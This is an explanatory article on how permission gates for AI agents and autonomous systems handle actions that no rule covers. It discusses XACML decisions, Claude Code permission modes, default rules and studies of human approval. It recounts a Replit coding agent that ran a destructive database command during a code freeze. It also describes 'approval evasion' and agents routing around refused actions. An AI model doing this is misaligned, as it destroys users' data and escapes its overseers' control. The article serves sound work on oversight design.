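# Escalation tiers for unexpected and rule-breaking actions in autonomous systems

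## Action tiers and the cases they leave out

An escalation tier is a class of actions that an autonomous system must hold back because no rule covers them or because they would break one of the system's limits. The three more familiar classes are actions the system may take alone, actions it may take once a person agrees, and actions it may not take. When an action falls in the escalation tier, the system notifies the person with authority over the rules, and someone then works out why the case arose.

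*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines an autonomous system as software, machines and people that together can act "with little or no human supervision". Its examples include road vehicles, medical and delivery robots, underwater craft and aircraft autopilots. Software agents also fit the definition. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and lets a language model decide, step by step, which actions to take and how many. The agent acts by calling tools, such as a database query, an email or a shell command. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can follow different steps, and a run can take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands.

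### The gate

Nobody can review and approve such behaviour in advance, so designers add a component, the gate, that checks actions one at a time. It receives each proposed action before the action runs and returns a decision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi in which the driving model generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer validates them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gate is part of the program around the language model. Anthropic's documentation explains that prompt instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the program's permission rules determine what runs.

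Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a runtime for tool-using agents, write the gate as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments of a call, Σ the current runtime state and P the policy in force. PROMPT means that the gate asks a person. Each rule in the policy has an outcome and three tests, on the tool's name, the arguments and the state. The rule applies only if the call passes all three, so the same call can get different outcomes at different times. In Agentao's read-only mode, the gate denies every tool that could change something. In its workspace mode, the gate allows controlled edits to project files and prompts for broad shell commands.

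Rules can also conflict. Agentao first runs its fixed safety checks and the current task's prohibitions, then applies the first matching rule. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, regardless of how specific they are, so a ban on all commands for Amazon's cloud service blocks a listing command even if a narrower rule allows it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the same three outcomes, called allow, prompt and forbidden, and applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. When Codex can safely split a chain of shell commands, it checks each part separately, so permission to stage a file does not also permit a command in the same chain that erases the disk. If no rule matches, a default rule applies.

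A tier is a class of actions that the gate treats alike. The approval tier holds the foreseen actions that run only after a person, the approver, says yes. Approval is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 used it at runtime. One way to assign actions to tiers is by how much they matter and whether anyone can undo them, as UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* do. In the slides, reading logs and editing a private working copy run automatically, a draft for colleagues triggers a notice, and sending email or publishing grades needs a person's approval of that exact effect. Deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure.

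Such a scheme works for effects that someone has thought to classify. Wang and colleagues argue that users cannot specify every permission before a task begins, because new sub-goals emerge and outside conditions change as the task proceeds.

### A constructed example

Suppose an operator tells a maintenance agent on a company's server to free disk space. The agent's two rules let it delete temporary files on its own but require it to ask before deleting logs. While looking for more space, it finds that old backups fill much of the disk. Shortening the backup service's retention period, which is how long it keeps each copy, would free more space than any other step. Neither rule mentions the retention period.

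The agent would change one number in a settings file, and the backup service, not the agent, would later delete the older copies. Rules about deleting logs or temporary files do not cover an edit to a setting.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem called *approval evasion*, in which a rule requires approval for one named action and the agent achieves the same effect through an action the rule does not name. It proposes attaching approval to a capability, such as the ability to send data outside the company, so that every route to the effect triggers the same check. This would narrow the gap, but it would protect the backups only if someone had already listed the destruction of old copies as a capability that needs approval.

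### Four conditions that can occur apart

The retention change is an unmapped action, meaning that no rule in force covers it. Such an action may or may not be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) describes a network policy for its internal use of Codex that lists expected destinations and blocked ones. The agent needs approval to reach an unfamiliar domain that is on neither list, though the domain may be harmless, such as one that hosts the manual for a software library.

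An out-of-distribution case is a situation unlike those the system was trained on, tested on or given rules for. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three ways this happens, using a car's traffic-sign detector as the example. The developers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they claim the car is safe. A car built for Europe leaves this domain when it encounters a Chinese sign. A European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is in the data because of how the developers tuned the training.

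In all three cases the car can brake, turn or drive on, and the rules cover each of these ordinary actions. Waymo describes a rarer scene in which a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is physically clear. A gate that tests only for free space would allow the car to drive past. Waymo's system includes a vision-language model trained to interpret unusual scenes, and its signal can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. So the fact that a rule matches a situation is weak evidence that the rule's author had that situation in mind.

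A constraint is a limit that the system is meant to keep whatever its task, and a familiar command can break one. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, was working under a code freeze that its user had repeated several times. It ran `npm run db:push`, which applied a destructive change to the live database. UT Austin's slides put the loss at the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although a restore later worked. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and no code enforced it. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work. These explanations are compatible, since the limit was clear but the gate had no rule that expressed it. A post at Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, mentions incidents in which Waymo's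 robotaxis failed to stop for school buses, which are common on American streets, whatever the technical cause of the failures.

Some constraints can be broken only over several steps. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they cross the barrier. Their policy function therefore takes four inputs: the agent, its path so far, the proposed next action and a state that all agents share. It returns the probability that the next action violates the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path and the shared state. An approver who sees only the last step can miss such violations for the same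 reason, and so can a gate like Agentao's unless its state Σ records the earlier steps.

The remaining condition is an action that is merely risky. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. When a revised estimate raises a claim from $4,800 to $7,200, the payment must wait for a senior reviewer. A mistake would be expensive, but whoever wrote the rule anticipated this kind of claim and named who should decide it, so it belongs in the approval tier.

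These conditions also combine. The retention change is unmapped and risky, but it comes up in an ordinary situation (disks fill all the time) and breaks no written constraint. If the company also had a rule that no process may reduce the stock of backups, the same edit would violate a constraint. Risk alone does not put an action in the escalation tier, but an out-of-distribution situation does if it casts doubt on whether the matching rule was meant for the case.

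### What the escalation tier adds

The escalation tier has three things that the allow, ask and deny tiers lack: a safe state, a rule owner and a cause review. The safe state is a condition the system can hold without harm while a decision is pending. The rule owner is the person or body with authority to decide the case and to change the rules. The cause review examines why the case reached this tier and what should change as a result.

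| Outcome | The action | Who answers | The rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | runs | nobody needs to | stay as they are |
| Ask | waits for a yes or no | the approver | stay as they are |
| Deny | does not run | the rule's author, in advance | stay as they are |
| Escalate | waits while the system holds a safe state | the rule owner | go to a cause review, which may change them |

The rule owner and the approver may be different people. In the disk-space example, a system administrator on duty can sensibly approve deleting last month's logs. But how long the company keeps its backups may be up to whoever is responsible for disaster recovery, and an administrator who approved deleting backups would then be making that person's decision.

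A system denies an action when someone has already considered that kind of action and ruled it out. Escalation is for cases that may reveal a problem with the rules, such as a gap, a conflict between two rules, or a limit that is wrong for conditions its author did not expect.

A power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 shows the difference, although the situation was foreseen. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage cut power to nearly a third of the city. The cars' rule was to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. They also sometimes requested a confirmation check, and a spike in these requests caused a backlog and delays on crowded streets. Answering each request helped only the car that sent it. Waymo then revisited the confirmation protocol, which dated from its early deployment,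 and began giving the cars more information about regional outages. A cause review makes that second step mandatory, when it would otherwise depend on an incident large enough to cause embarrassment.

Published designs use "escalate" more narrowly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* uses the term to mean sending one decision to a higher authority, which may be a person, an agent with wider powers or an outside workflow. The agent waits for the response and continues accordingly, but the design does not require anyone to reconsider the policy.

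The controller that Bhadane and colleagues describe has seven outcomes, including denial and pausing. It denies a commitment that no actor may make, such as selling a class of insurance that the company has not filed with the regulator, and they point out that escalation cannot make such a commitment permissible. It pauses when it cannot determine which version of a policy governs, for instance when the changeover between two versions assigns a case to neither. The pause addresses one defect in the rules, but their classification of failures leaves out obligations that the policy never encoded, such as the unmentioned retention period.

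Their point about prohibited commitments is also an objection to handling constraint violations in any way other than denial. The objection holds for reviewers, who have no authority to waive a prohibition, but a rule owner sometimes does. Where a regulator sets the rule, the owner is outside the company and the action will in practice stay blocked. The constraint still holds during escalation because the action does not run, and the rule owner learns that the system ran into the limit and why.

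The closest published equivalent is the fourth category of action in Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026). The first three are actions that are always forbidden, actions that policy permits but the session's context counts against, and actions that the gate denies by default but the context supports. The fourth, "defer", covers actions whose risk the gate cannot determine because the context is insufficient, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, if an agent starts to replace access credentials outside the usual maintenance window, the system suspends the action until further validation, added constraints or human oversight resolves the doubt. This is close to a safe state, but the doubt is about whether this particular credential change is legitimate, and the category does not separately address whether the rules are adequate.

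The gate described in *Faramesh* (2026) would help with that question. It permits, defers or denies an action based on a standardised description of the action, the set of policies and the state of the system, and it records each decision so that someone can replay it later under different policies. A rule owner drafting a rule on backup retention could test it on past cases to see which ones it would have decided differently.

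## Where an action that no rule covers ends up

When no rule matches an action, a gate usually puts it in one of the tiers meant for foreseen actions, and so lets it run, asks a person, or refuses. The gate then handles it exactly like the actions that somebody assigned to that tier on purpose. The default rule, often a single line in a settings file, determines which tier the action joins.

### Four decisions in XACML

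In access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which data, the standard term for the result when no rule covers a request is "NotApplicable". The term comes from XACML, a language for writing access rules that the standards consortium OASIS maintains. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013) divides the handling of requests between two components. The evaluator (officially the policy decision point) works out what the rules imply for a request. The enforcement point controls access to the resource by getting a decision from the evaluator and carrying it out.

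The evaluator returns one of four values, which OASIS defines as follows:

- **Permit**: the rules grant the request.
- **Deny**: the rules refuse the request.
- **NotApplicable**: the evaluator has no policy that applies to the request.
- **Indeterminate**: the evaluator could not evaluate the request, for example because a needed fact was missing, the network failed while it was fetching policies, or a calculation divided by zero.

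In XACML, an action that no rule covers normally produces NotApplicable. Suppose the operator in the disk-space example writes the agent's two rules in XACML. The first permits the deletion of temporary files. The second permits the deletion of logs but attaches an obligation, an operation that the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision. Here, it must get an administrator's approval. When the agent asks to shorten the backup retention period, the conditions of both rules are false, so neither applies and the policy returns NotApplicable.

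NotApplicable and Indeterminate results need different remedies. An Indeterminate result can come with a list of the missing facts, which the enforcement point may add before resending the request. If the result is NotApplicable because no rule exists, more facts won't help, and somebody has to write the rule.

The evaluator can treat a request as if no rule covered it when a rule exists but the request lacks the information needed to check it. Suppose the company adds a rule that forbids any change leaving fewer than 30 backups, and the request does not state how many would remain. The rule's target, which selects the requests it covers, looks up that number. If the number is missing and a setting called MustBePresent is true, the result is Indeterminate. If the setting is false, which is the default, the evaluator treats the missing number as an empty collection, the comparison comes out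 false, and the rule does not apply. The evaluator then gives the same answer as it would if the company had no constraint on backups.

### From four decisions to two

Access is either granted or denied, so the system must eventually reduce the four values to two. OASIS specifies two places where this can happen.

There are three kinds of enforcement point. A base enforcement point follows Permit and Deny, but its behaviour on the other two values is undefined. A deny-biased one refuses access on everything except Permit, and a permit-biased one grants access on everything except Deny.

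The other place is the combining algorithm, which the evaluator uses to merge the results of several rules. Most of these algorithms can return NotApplicable. Deny-overrides, for instance, returns Deny if any rule denies, and NotApplicable if no rule permits, denies or fails. Deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny never return NotApplicable. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule permits and Deny otherwise, while permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule denies and Permit otherwise. OASIS suggests using these two at the top level of a policy, where they guarantee a definite answer.

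For a policy with a single rule and no obligations, the outcomes are:

| Result of the rule | Base enforcement point | Deny-biased enforcement point | Permit-biased enforcement point | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | grants | grants | grants | Permit | Permit |
| Deny | refuses | refuses | refuses | Deny | Deny |
| NotApplicable | undefined | refuses | grants | Deny | Permit |
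| Indeterminate | undefined | refuses | grants | Deny | Permit |

The same two rules about temporary files and logs can therefore block the retention change or allow it, depending on a choice that has nothing to do with backups. The last row also matters for constraints. If the ban on leaving fewer than 30 backups now has MustBePresent set to true, the missing number makes the ban Indeterminate. Since no rule returned Deny, the evaluator returns Permit under permit-unless-deny, and the backups are deleted even though the company wrote a constraint that covers the action.

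The two methods differ in what the enforcement point can log. A biased enforcement point receives NotApplicable and can log it before refusing or granting access. With deny-unless-permit, the evaluator converts NotApplicable to an ordinary Deny before returning it, so the enforcement point's log cannot show whether a rule prohibited the action or no rule covered it.

An escalation tier in XACML could use an obligation to tell the enforcement point to hold the action and notify the rule owner. In the OASIS draft of version 4.0 from September 2024, however, an operator cannot attach that obligation directly to an action that no rule covers, because the evaluator does not pass on obligations from a rule whose result was NotApplicable or Indeterminate. The operator could instead add a last rule that matches every request and denies it with the notification attached, and use the first-applicable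 algorithm, which stops at the first rule that gives a result. This would catch the retention change but miss evaluation errors, because an error in an earlier rule halts the evaluation before it reaches the last one.

The other difficulty is that a permit-biased enforcement point grants access when it receives a Deny with an obligation it does not recognize. An operator who attached "notify the storage team" to a denial could therefore undo the denial.

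An implementer can still add a separate tier that holds the action and calls somebody, because the behaviour of a base enforcement point on NotApplicable is undefined. OASIS also notes that a biased enforcement point may consult another evaluator or reformulate the request before deciding. The four values and both "unless" algorithms remain in OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor that does not depend on the XML file format. A companion OASIS draft describes XACML 4.0 as the XML version of that language.

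### A proposal from 2004

The idea that a missing rule deserves its own treatment is at least two decades old. In *Handling NotApplicable* (2004), a message to the mailing list for XACML developers, the programmer Argyn Kuketayev described a web application that refused any request unless the evaluator returned Permit. NotApplicable and Deny had the same effect for the person making the request, but Kuketayev logged them differently. A denial was logged as a warning and NotApplicable as an error or alert, because NotApplicable meant that the evaluator had not found a policy or that something worse had happened, and unlike a denial, "this should be dealt with."

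The respondent on the list treated the message as a question about bias. He or she explained that most implementers, like Kuketayev, refused anything without a specific permit, that some preferred the opposite, and that the standard allowed both. The respondent did not address the logging.

Kuketayev's scheme amounts to a simple cause review, without a safe state or a named rule owner. But it needs only one extra branch in the logging code, so designers should add a more elaborate tier only if they can show that it works better. For the disk-space agent, an alert reading "no policy covers changes to backup retention" would give the operator most of what they need to write the missing rule.

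### One unmatched call in Claude Code

In Claude Code, what happens to an action that no rule covers can vary widely with the permission mode, which sets how much the agent may do without asking. Suppose the operator runs the disk-space task with an allow rule for deleting temporary files and an ask rule for deleting logs. The agent proposes a shell command that changes the retention period in the backup service's settings file, outside the working directory (the folder the session is working in).

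Anthropic describes six steps for checking such a call when a developer builds an agent on Claude Code:

1. Hooks, which are checks the operator has programmed, can block the call.
2. Deny rules can block it.
3. Ask rules can send it for confirmation.
4. The permission mode can approve it.
5. Allow rules can approve it.
6. A callback, a function in the developer's own program, decides whatever is left, for instance by asking a person.

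The operator has set no hooks or deny rules, and the ask rule covers only logs, so the retention command reaches the fourth step without a decision.

In Manual mode (`default` in the settings), Claude Code then checks the command against the allow rules, finds no match, and asks the user. A scheduled job may have no user to ask, in which case Claude Code denies the call unless the operator has supplied another means of approval, such as a callback, according to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026. Non-interactive runs now start in Manual mode unless the operator chooses another. The same command under the same rules may therefore prompt the operator in an interactive session but be denied in a scheduled job.

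The `dontAsk` mode denies every call that would otherwise lead to a prompt, unless an installed extension approves the call. Anthropic intends it for automated pipelines in which a session must never wait for input. It denies the retention change. It also denies the deletion of logs, because the ask rule for logs would have led to a prompt.

In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code approves the retention change at the fourth step. Deny and ask rules still apply because they come earlier. A few actions, such as a recognised attempt to delete the whole file system or the user's home directory, do not get automatic approval in any mode. A list of allowed tools does not narrow this mode, so if a developer allows only the file-reading tool, Claude Code still approves shell commands and edits.

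The fourth mode, `auto`, is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. Claude Code applies explicit rules first. It then approves most read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else, including the retention command, to a classifier. The classifier is a second language model that allows or blocks each action it reviews.

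| Mode | Deleting logs (an ask rule matches) | Shortening backup retention (no rule matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, with a user present | asks | asks |
| Manual, with nobody to ask | denies | denies |
| `dontAsk` | denies | denies |
| `bypassPermissions` | asks | runs the command |
| `auto` | asks | classifier decides |

The oddest result is in the `bypassPermissions` row, where Claude Code stops before an action that would lose some logs, which the operator foresaw, but goes ahead with one that would lose backups, which the operator didn't foresee. In the first three rows the two actions get the same treatment, so the outcome doesn't show that one of them exposed a missing rule.

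It is hard to predict what the classifier would do in `auto` mode. Its default list of blocked actions includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session and modifying shared infrastructure. The retention change might count as either, but the command itself only edits a number. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier contain the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups. They omit the calls' results so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. This precaution is sensible, but the classifier would receive an instruction to free disk space and an edit to a setting without the directory listing that showed the agent how many backups were at risk.

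The file's location also matters. If the operator had started the session in the backup service's folder, the agent could have changed the number with its file-editing tool, and Claude Code would have approved the edit without running the classifier, unless the file was on a list of protected paths.

If the classifier blocks the change, Claude Code notifies the user and lists the action among recent blocks, where the user can approve another attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A non-interactive run usually has no way to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, which an administrator can supply. The problem can reach the rule owner this way, but only if somebody notices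 the pattern and reports it.

### Default rules in two agent libraries

Cohorte AI's *Approval Tiers* documents a permissions library for agents. If an action matches no policy, the library uses the agent's default tier, which is autonomous unless the operator changes it. In the autonomous tier, the agent proceeds. In the soft tier, another agent or an automated system should approve the action, and in the strong tier a person must. Operators write policies with conditions on details such as the action's name and the resource it affects, and if several policies match, the strictest tier applies.

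One of the sample policies puts any action named "delete" or "rollback" in the strong tier. Under that policy, the disk-space agent would need a person's approval to delete a log, but if the retention change reached the library as an "update", it would match no rule and go ahead. The library separately checks whether the agent has permission for the action, so the default tier cannot give an agent powers it lacks. But a maintenance agent probably has permission to edit configuration files, since that is much of its job.

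Cohorte AI also shows how to write a catch-all policy, whose empty condition matches every request and puts it in the soft tier. Because the strictest matching tier applies, this policy overrides any policy that marks an action as autonomous, so the agent would need approval even to delete temporary files. An operator who wants to catch only unforeseen actions should instead change the default tier, which applies only when no policy matches.

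Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a chapter in a tutorial on writing policies for agents, adds a third outcome, "escalate", to allow and deny. The policy format in the example supports only those two actions, so the rules for transferring funds and sending email use "deny" with a message containing the phrase "requires human approval". A few lines of Python check the reason for each denial and, if it contains this phrase, queue the request for a human reviewer. The request fails if nobody answers within five minutes.

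With this encoding, a program that does not check for the phrase treats the result as a denial and stops, which is the safer mistake. The weakness is that the wording of an explanatory message now controls behaviour. Microsoft points out that if someone edits the message and removes the phrase, the rule changes from escalation to denial, and nobody notices until a real transfer fails. Conversely, a flat ban would turn into a request for approval if its message read "always blocked, even if the change requires human approval elsewhere".

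The tutorial's escalation outcome is actually an approval tier, because it covers only actions that the policy lists by name. The policy allows unlisted actions by default. In the sample output, a file-writing tool matches no rule, and the program lets it run with the reason "No rules matched; default action applied". The retention change would run for the same reason, while an email to a colleague would wait for a person's approval. The reason string does record the gap, so an operator could search for it and raise the kind of alert that Kuketayev used.

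### The argument for denial by default

Security engineers have long preferred the opposite default, in which a system denies access unless a rule allows it. E. Glaser suggested in 1965 that systems should base access on permission rather than exclusion, and by 1975 the principle was called *fail-safe defaults*.

One argument for denying access by default is that the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects they need to protect. If the default is denial, those objects stay closed.

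The second is about which mistakes get noticed. An error in a mechanism that grants access tends to shut out somebody who should have got in, and that person complains until somebody fixes it. If the mechanism instead works by excluding people, an error tends to let in somebody who should have stayed out, which may go unnoticed because it disrupts nothing in normal use. The same reasoning also applies to the code underneath the rules.

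In the disk-space example, if the gate wrongly refuses the retention change, the disk stays full and the operator looks into it. If the gate wrongly permits it, the backup service deletes old copies over the following nights, the disk warnings stop, and the task looks like a success until someone needs a file from four months ago.

The second argument is weaker for agents because it depends on the refused party complaining, and an agent may try something else instead. If the gate blocks the retention change and the agent then frees enough space by deleting logs with the administrator's approval, the operator sees a finished task and may never hear about the refusal. The backups are safe, but the gap in the rules remains. Some refusals in Claude Code are similarly easy to miss. For example, according to Anthropic, if the classifier's response is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action without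 the usual notification or an entry in the list of recent blocks.

Denial is also safe only when doing nothing is safe. A server can usually leave its disk alone for an hour, but a car in moving traffic can't simply do nothing. When doing nothing is safe, denial is clearly the better of the two simple defaults, because a needless refusal wastes some time, while wrongly allowing an action can destroy the backups.

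### Cases the default rule never reaches

A default rule applies only when no other rule matches, so a broad rule can keep it from applying to actions the operator never considered. Suppose the backup service has a command-line tool called `backupctl`, and the operator, tired of approving status checks, allows every command that starts with that name. The agent can now run `backupctl set-retention 7`, which shortens the retention period and destroys older backups. The gate allows the command because it matches the rule, even though the operator had only status checks in mind. In XACML terms the result is Permit, so neither a deny-biased enforcement point nor an alert on NotApplicable has any effect.

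Rules for whole groups of tools have the same effect. Claude Code can connect to outside servers that offer the agent tools, and a developer can allow all the tools from one server with a single pattern. The pattern matches on names, so it would also cover tools that the server's maintainers add later. Anthropic warns of a related problem with the callback at the sixth step. If an allow rule has already approved a call, the callback never runs, so any safety checks in it are skipped. Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a hook, which runs before all the rules.

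Claude Code limits some of this breadth. It ignores patterns that would allow every tool from every server. When it enters auto mode, it also suspends rules that effectively permit arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing all shell commands or all commands that start a Python interpreter. Claude Code applies explicit rules before the classifier, so a rule allowing every shell command would leave the classifier very little to review. But narrower rules stay in effect. Anthropic's list of suspended rules has no category that obviously includes the `backupctl` rule, and nothing in that rule's text shows that its author meant to allow only status checks.

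Broad ask and deny rules also catch actions that nobody foresaw. If the operator requires approval for every `backupctl` command, the retention change reaches the approver as one more routine request from the backup tool. This is safer than letting the change run without approval, but nothing marks the request as one that the rule's author did not consider.

Classifiers with a fixed set of labels absorb unforeseen actions in a different way. In a common design, the classifier computes a probability pₖ(x) for each label k, given an input x, and returns the label with the highest one:

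f(x) = argmaxₖ pₖ(x), where Σₖ pₖ(x) = 1

A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across its known labels, so it has no "none of these" outcome unless its designers add one. If the labels are all European traffic signs, it will classify a Chinese sign as one of them. A rule evaluator can return NotApplicable because it tests each rule separately and every test can fail.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a language model, so it doesn't have to compute its answer this way, but it has the same limitation because its verdict is either allow or block. Claude Code also denies an action when the verdict is missing, but this results from technical failures, such as a timeout or an unreadable response. An action unlike anything on the classifier's lists can still get a normal verdict. When the verdict is to block, the reason given in most sessions is the name of the rule that the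 classifier matched, such as data exfiltration. An unforeseen action may therefore be recorded under the most similar known danger, and a person reading the record would conclude that an existing rule had worked as intended.

Designers can write rules for cases where they expect a classifier to lack information, and Anthropic has done so in at least two places. One rule covers commands that forcibly delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the conversation does not show what the variable contains, the classifier cannot tell what the command would delete, so it blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path. The other rule covers publishing material to a code repository. If the classifier cannot establish whether the repository is public, it does not block on that ground alone and judges the material by its other rules. The different defaults are reasonable because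 a deletion may be impossible to undo, while blocking every upload to a repository of unknown status would stop a lot of ordinary work.

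## Why approval or denial alone can fail

When a gate does not let an unforeseen action run, it usually sends the action to a person for approval or refuses it. Asking for approval works only if the person notices what is unusual about the request and has the authority to decide. If the gate refuses, somebody has to learn of the refusal, and the agent must not do something worse instead. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on how often these conditions are met.

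### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled test of how well people review permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of Claude Code's auto mode classifier on the same commands.

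The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
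| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either one could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and some may have assumed that a command in a test environment could do no harm. Developers guarding their own production database might do better. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The article does not report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*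 reports that auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on ordinary internal use.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the article, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

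The human result is more informative about unforeseen actions than the classifier's result. Someone who approves a clearly dangerous command will probably also approve a changed number in a backup setting. The classifier, however, was checking for dangers its designers had largely anticipated, so its 89% is weak evidence of how it would handle an action nobody had thought of.

### Approval in everyday use

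Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, after earlier reporting 93%. The high rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern safe commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Users may reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently, so this rate doesn't purely measure attention. But it does show that the same group of users will read a request and object to it in some circumstances.

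The form of the request may matter. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line, which gives the approver less information than a plan or a view of file changes.

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true figures may be higher.

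Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow almost anything. The share of users with such shell rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% had used `bypassPermissions` mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

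Approval fatigue therefore affects unmapped actions even when no prompt appears, as with the broad `backupctl` rule that let the retention change run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some reports involving both.

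Users who approve actions frequently can still be supervising the agent, though. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports usage data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of judging each step. This can catch an agent that gradually strays from its task, but it is less likely to catch a single quick edit to a setting.

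### Rare threats and attention

People did much better at spotting dangerous commands in a browser game. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some were attacks. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole file system, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one that reads stored cloud credentials.

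People caught a similar share of unwanted actions in another experiment where such actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

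| Study | Requests that deserved a no | Share of these that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one planted in each session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | about 34% of commands | about 66% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

The rarity of threats may explain much of the difference. By Bayes' rule, a reader's odds that a command is dangerous are the odds before reading it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in it. If a third of commands are threats, the odds before reading are 1 to 2. If one in 50 is a threat, they are 1 to 49, so the evidence must be about 25 times as strong to leave the reader equally suspicious.

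The three studies can't isolate this effect. The players knew their task was to find threats and were keeping score, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do. The actions also differed. Most of Yan's participants approved a low-stakes action, an unrequested call to the airport.

Better evidence about rarity comes from research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Psychologists use two measures to separate how well people can tell targets from other items and how readily they report one. If H is the share of real targets that a person reports, F is the share of false alarms, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then:

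sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task in which 40–60% of trials had a target with one in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, rose sharply, by a standardised difference of 1.80. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. Larger differences in frequency produced larger shifts. There were signs of publication bias, which may exaggerate the effect, and the result may not carry over to reading commands, which is different from searching pictures.

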